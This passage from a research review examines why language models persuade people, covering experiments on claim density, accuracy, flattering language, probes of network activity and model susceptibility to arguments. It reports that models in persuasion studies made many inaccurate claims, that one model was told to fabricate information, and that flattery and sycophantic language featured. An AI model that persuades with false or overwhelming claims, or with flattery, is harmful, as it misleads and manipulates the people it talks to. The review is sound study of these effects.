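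No study has yet shown that an influence effect in a language model is accidental. The PolyPythias models offer an inexpensive first step, because their weights and training text are public and none has had post-training. Researchers could compare the probability of "true" after new and repeated statements in all ten seeds of the largest size, if models this small can judge simple statements at all. They could also check when in training the effect appears. Models of this family begin to give non-random answers around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when earlier work found that induction heads form. If the repetition effect appeared at the same time, copying would become a more plausible cause, though many other abilities develop then too.

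## Explaining why models change people's minds

When a model changes a person's mind rather than its own answers, an explanation has to cover both what the person responded to, such as facts, flattery or confident wording, and why the model wrote it. Experiments have provided much better answers to the first question than to the second.

### What makes political chatbots persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then rated their agreement again. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement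 between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

The table shows how various changes affected persuasion and the accuracy of the models' claims.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | +1.59 | Higher, when later training was the same |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 points |
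| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence, instead of a basic one | +2.29 | −16 points in the newer GPT-4o, compared with all other prompts |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 | – |

Scale had a clear effect only among models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves in the same way. Among models post-trained by their developers, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o are presumably the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference between them to post-training.

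The reward model had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 to 9 points, which made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

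The researchers also assigned each conversation one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence did best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic one. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

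To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in the conversations, and it found 466,769. Its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts were more persuasive when they produced more claims per conversation, a measure this literature calls information density or claim density. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models with developers' post-training.

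About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share was lower in the most persuasive set-ups. The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of which were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have been lower in the most persuasive set-ups because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones.

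### Tailored messages and conversation

Two popular theories would have predicted different results. The first is that a message persuades better if it fits the listener's traits and beliefs. The second, the elaboration likelihood model, is that people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested both in two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on what teachers may discuss in school. GPT-4 sent some participants a single general message and others a single message tailored to them. The rest had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued with them or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions and offering no arguments. Attitudes mostly moved by 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message and the six-turn argument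 were not reliably more effective than the general message, and the interview was often the least effective.

Argyle and colleagues' result on conversation seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. But a 41% gain on an effect of 3 points is about 1.2 points, and Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points. They also found that the core arguments were much the same in every condition. If people respond mainly to what they are told, a conversation that adds no new arguments should add little persuasion.

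### Models against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Most conversations were about one of ten UK policy positions, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament among such workers, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

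| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | The models' advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the model that had beaten them. They also saw how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the model would have written in their place. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the models' average.

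The researchers then limited the models to human speed and length. Replies shrank from 294 words to about 55 and took 92 seconds instead of less than one. The models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7). The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned dropped by almost 12 points, about twice the drop in their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood.

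*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a September 2026 follow-up with participants who returned after five to ten months. Among them, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Whether the number of claims is the cause

Claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and model persuaders. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they no longer found a clear difference between models and people. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

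However, none of these experiments assigned the number of claims at random. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the prompts, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model write longer, more confident or better organised messages. Suppose that a prompt adds $\Delta n$ claims, that each claim has a true effect of $b$ points, and that everything else the prompt changes adds $d$ points. The rise in persuasion is then

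$$b\,\Delta n + d$$

Dividing this by the number of extra claims gives $b + d/\Delta n$, which is larger than $b$ whenever the other changes help. If a prompt added 8 claims and 2.4 points, each claim would appear to add 0.30 points. But if half of the gain came from the messages' length, each claim would add only 0.15 points.

The published results for the reward model also fit the account poorly. With it, the open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the reward model added. It must have been selecting replies for something else as well, perhaps better arguments or a better tone.

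The second is the tie between the coached debaters and the slowed-down models. Coaching raised the number of claims the debaters made by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made about 4.6 afterwards. The models made about 12 and persuaded people no better. So either the debaters' claims were more effective, or the debaters also persuaded people in some way that the claim count leaves out.

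Limiting the models does not show whether the number of claims drives persuasion, because the limit also reduced length and speed. It cut words more than claims. The model's share of a typical conversation fell from roughly 1,900 words to 350, while the number of claims per hundred words rose from about 2 to more than 3. This suggests that persuasion depends on the total amount of material rather than its density, but the relevant total could be the number of claims or the number of words.

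Length is hard to separate from content in other studies too. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that asking a model for different persuasive styles changes the length of its output considerably, and that trying to shorten the output can make it less persuasive.

An experiment could separate the effects of claims and length by varying them independently. In one set of conversations, message length, delay and number of turns would be fixed, and the model would be randomly assigned to include one, three or six claims from a list approved by fact-checkers. In another set, the number of claims would be fixed and the length would vary. The rest of each message would give reasons and examples without checkable facts. It shouldn't restate the main point, because repetition can make a statement seem truer (the illusory truth effect). If persuasion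 rose with the number of claims at a fixed length, that would support the claim-density account.

The experiment should also test why claims work. *AI out-persuades expert humans* lists three possibilities: each claim may add a little, more claims may make it likelier that one of them suits the listener, or people may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The second possibility predicts diminishing returns. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being the one that convinces a particular person, the chance that at least one of $n$ claims succeeds is

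$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

This is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. If the third possibility is right, true but irrelevant claims would also help, so some conversations should include them.

### People's trouble in telling true claims from false ones

In the contest with expert humans, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If people weighed each claim, the accurate ones should have persuaded more. The share of false claims was also almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied (correlation of 0.05).

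Experiments with quiz questions support the same conclusion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer to two-option questions. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. Claude's misleading arguments therefore changed accuracy at least as much as its helpful ones. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

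Models may change people's minds partly because people trust the source, rather than because of the arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions in turn with a model that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable model more often than the unreliable one (67% against 21%). Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Participants also followed models more often than human advisers (83% against 65%).

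Participants can become suspicious, though. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage shrank by about a point with each question, mostly because people stopped accepting its wrong answers. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade makes the chatbot less persuasive. The effect of a claim thus depends partly on what people think of its source, and counting claims can't measure this.

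### Arguments and knowledge in the training text

The second part of the explanation concerns the model. According to a corpus explanation, a model learns to persuade from its training text, which is full of speeches, advertisements and arguments. Some of this text also records which arguments worked. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, for example, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change it. A model trained to predict such text should be able to write similar arguments and support them with facts it learned in training.

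This is a weaker claim than a corpus explanation of why models are susceptible to influence. It only requires the corpus to contain good arguments, not examples of people being convinced by them.

Experiments provide some support. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) used social media posts to build 1.57 million pairs of less and more persuasive versions of the same content. Training on natural and synthetic examples made smaller models considerably more persuasive on an automated benchmark, rather than in conversations with people. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations and found no significant gain in how much the models persuaded people. Perhaps 9,000 examples were too few, or pretraining had already taught the models what these conversations contain.

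The role of knowledge is also uncertain. Larger models usually know more, and they were more persuasive than smaller models with the same later training. But *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) cites human data in which this advantage mostly disappeared after researchers accounted for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. Very small models may persuade badly because they are bad at conversation. Among capable models, the number of claims may also depend on how readily a model volunteers facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that a newer model made about 2.9 times as many claims per message when given the same persuasion prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, though this was not a controlled comparison of models.

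Researchers could test the role of knowledge by having a model argue about invented local disputes, which it can't have read about. They would give it no facts, five facts or thirty. If thirty facts made the model as persuasive as it is on real issues, knowledge from pretraining would matter mainly because it supplies claims. If the model was already that persuasive without any facts, its persuasiveness would have to come from how it argues.

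### Agreeable language from preference training

A second explanation is that preference training teaches models to sound understanding, and that people yield more easily to a partner who seems to understand them. The best-known evidence comes from *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), first published in 2025. Dönmez and Falenska had three models reply to political posts on ChangeMyView and compared the replies with human comments that had earned a delta. Classifiers scored every text for nine social functions, including sharing knowledge, giving support and expressing trust in the other person.

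Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the one in the title. Among successful human comments, trust was the second rarest of the nine. GPT-3.5-turbo also mirrored the original poster more than successful humans did. When a post offered support or shared knowledge, the model's reply was more likely to do the same.

The researchers then showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a successful human comment and a reply from GPT-3.5-turbo. In 83% of cases, the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. The crowdworkers were guessing what would persuade another person. The human comments had changed someone's mind, but nobody knows whether the model's replies would have.

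The link to preference training is also an inference, since Dönmez and Falenska did not test any model before and after that stage. One of their results counts slightly against it, because all three models used the language of trust almost constantly, including Mistral-7B-instruct, which the paper describes as the only one that was not a chat model. The models could therefore have learned this language from example answers in supervised fine-tuning, a stage at which much of models' sycophancy is already present.

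It is also unclear whether such language persuades. Successful human comments were more likely than unsuccessful ones to share knowledge and express similarity, and the models did less of both than the successful humans. The models' lower rate of sharing knowledge seems at odds with the claim-density account, which holds that models persuade by supplying more information. The two findings may not conflict, though, because the classifiers measure a text's tone rather than its number of facts, and the models in this study are old. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites research with the opposite pattern, in which models appealed more to logic and humans relied on support and trust.

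Limiting the models' speed and length also lowered participants' feeling of being understood by 6.8 points, so warmth may have contributed to the models' advantage. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with success, but a persuader may flatter more when the other person is already friendly and about to agree. A direct test would have people talk with the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 from before and after preference training. A second test would remove the sympathetic phrases from a model's replies and keep the arguments unchanged.

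### Finding persuasion in a network's activity

A mechanistic explanation would describe how the network chooses its arguments. In the closest work so far, *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on the activity of Llama-3.2-3B while it processed dialogues in which one speaker tried to persuade another. One probe estimated whether the attempt was succeeding, and another estimated whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. Others estimated the listener's personality.

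GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues, about 100 for each category. The researchers then tested the probes on two other sets of dialogues. In one, people tried to persuade others to donate to charity, and in the other, both speakers were language models.

The success probe worked best at about the point where the listener decided. This was usually between turns 8 and 12 in the human dialogues, which averaged 20 turns, and in the last turn or two in the artificial dialogues. In one failed attempt, the probe's estimate of success dropped sharply when the listener refused, then rose again when the speakers wished each other a nice day, apparently because the probe had learned to treat friendliness as a sign of success.

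The strategy probe mostly detected appeals to credibility in the human dialogues, consistent with earlier analyses of the same data. Its accuracy is hard to judge because GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a persuader was using (Cohen's κ = 0.33). The researchers therefore compared the probe with another language model's labels. They also found that extraverted listeners tended to receive more emotional appeals, but the text-based estimates of extraversion were unreliable.

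These probes were applied to a small network as it read dialogues written by other people or models. They show that the network represents something about persuasion when it reads, but not that a model uses the same information when it writes. To explain persuasion, researchers would need to record the persuading model's activity and find, for example, a direction in it that distinguishes emotional from logical appeals. They could then add or remove this direction during conversations with people. If persuasion changed while the number of claims stayed the same, they would have found a mechanism inside the model that affects listeners.

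### Length and confidence

The remaining explanation is that models have habits, such as writing long answers, that happen to persuade people without being evidence for what the model says. If raters prefer thorough replies, a model may learn to write at length in every task, including persuasion, even though nobody trained it to persuade. This explanation is only loosely an accidental one, because the persuasive effect would be a by-product but the habit itself could come directly from the model's training data.

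Liu and colleagues looked for such features in their quiz conversations. Claude wrote 70 words per question, while human persuaders wrote 14. It also used more maximisers, which are words like "completely" and "totally" that express an extreme degree. The researchers estimated that word count, analysed on its own, could account for about 6.5 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage, though this was only borderline significant. When they analysed five features together, only maximisers remained significant, and they suggest that Claude's very confident claims may have helped it.

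The joint analysis supports that idea less than it seems to. Word count still had the larger estimated contribution, 4.8 points compared with 1.4 for maximisers, but the margin of error for word count was wide enough to include zero. DeepSeek v3, which Liu and colleagues tested in a second study, used even more maximisers than Claude but was less persuasive. In the contest with expert humans, the models used fewer maximisers than the people did and were still more persuasive. Confident wording may have helped Claude in a short quiz, but it does not explain the advantage of models in general.

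Length has better support, since limiting both length and speed removed the models' advantage over coached debaters. The claim-density experiment would test whether long messages persuade because of what they contain. Speed could also matter, because instant, long replies leave people less time to think of objections. If so, the models' effects should fade faster than those of human persuaders, but the follow-up found no sign of this.

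### Susceptibility and the power to persuade

A model that changes its answers more easily in response to arguments might also be better at persuading people. If a network represents what makes an argument convincing, it could use that information both to judge arguments and to write them.

The little evidence available suggests the opposite. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive. Both trends could result from general ability, in which case they wouldn't be evidence for or against a common mechanism.

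*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) measured both how well models persuade and how easily they are persuaded in the same models, but with other models as the targets. One model chose an action in a morally ambiguous scenario, and another tried to change its decision. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B were the easiest to persuade, changing their decisions in almost half of the scenarios. The models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. If both depended on the same ability, we would expect them to vary together more closely.

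No study seems to have measured both properties with people as the targets. Such a study would need many models, because comparing two or three would mostly reveal differences in general ability. It would also need several tests of each property. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated tests of persuasion on 15 models and found that the rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first in two tests and last in another. Some models refused certain tasks, so their scores reflected willingness as well as skill.

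Experiments have changed how persuasive a model is while presumably leaving its own susceptibility to persuasion the same. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to choose among replies that the persuading model had written, which made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. Limiting the length and speed of replies made models less persuasive. Neither change altered the persuading model's weights, so neither should affect how it responds to somebody else's argument. To test whether susceptibility affects persuasiveness, researchers could remove the thousand weights that make Llama-3.1-8B defer to users and check whether people still find its arguments as convincing.
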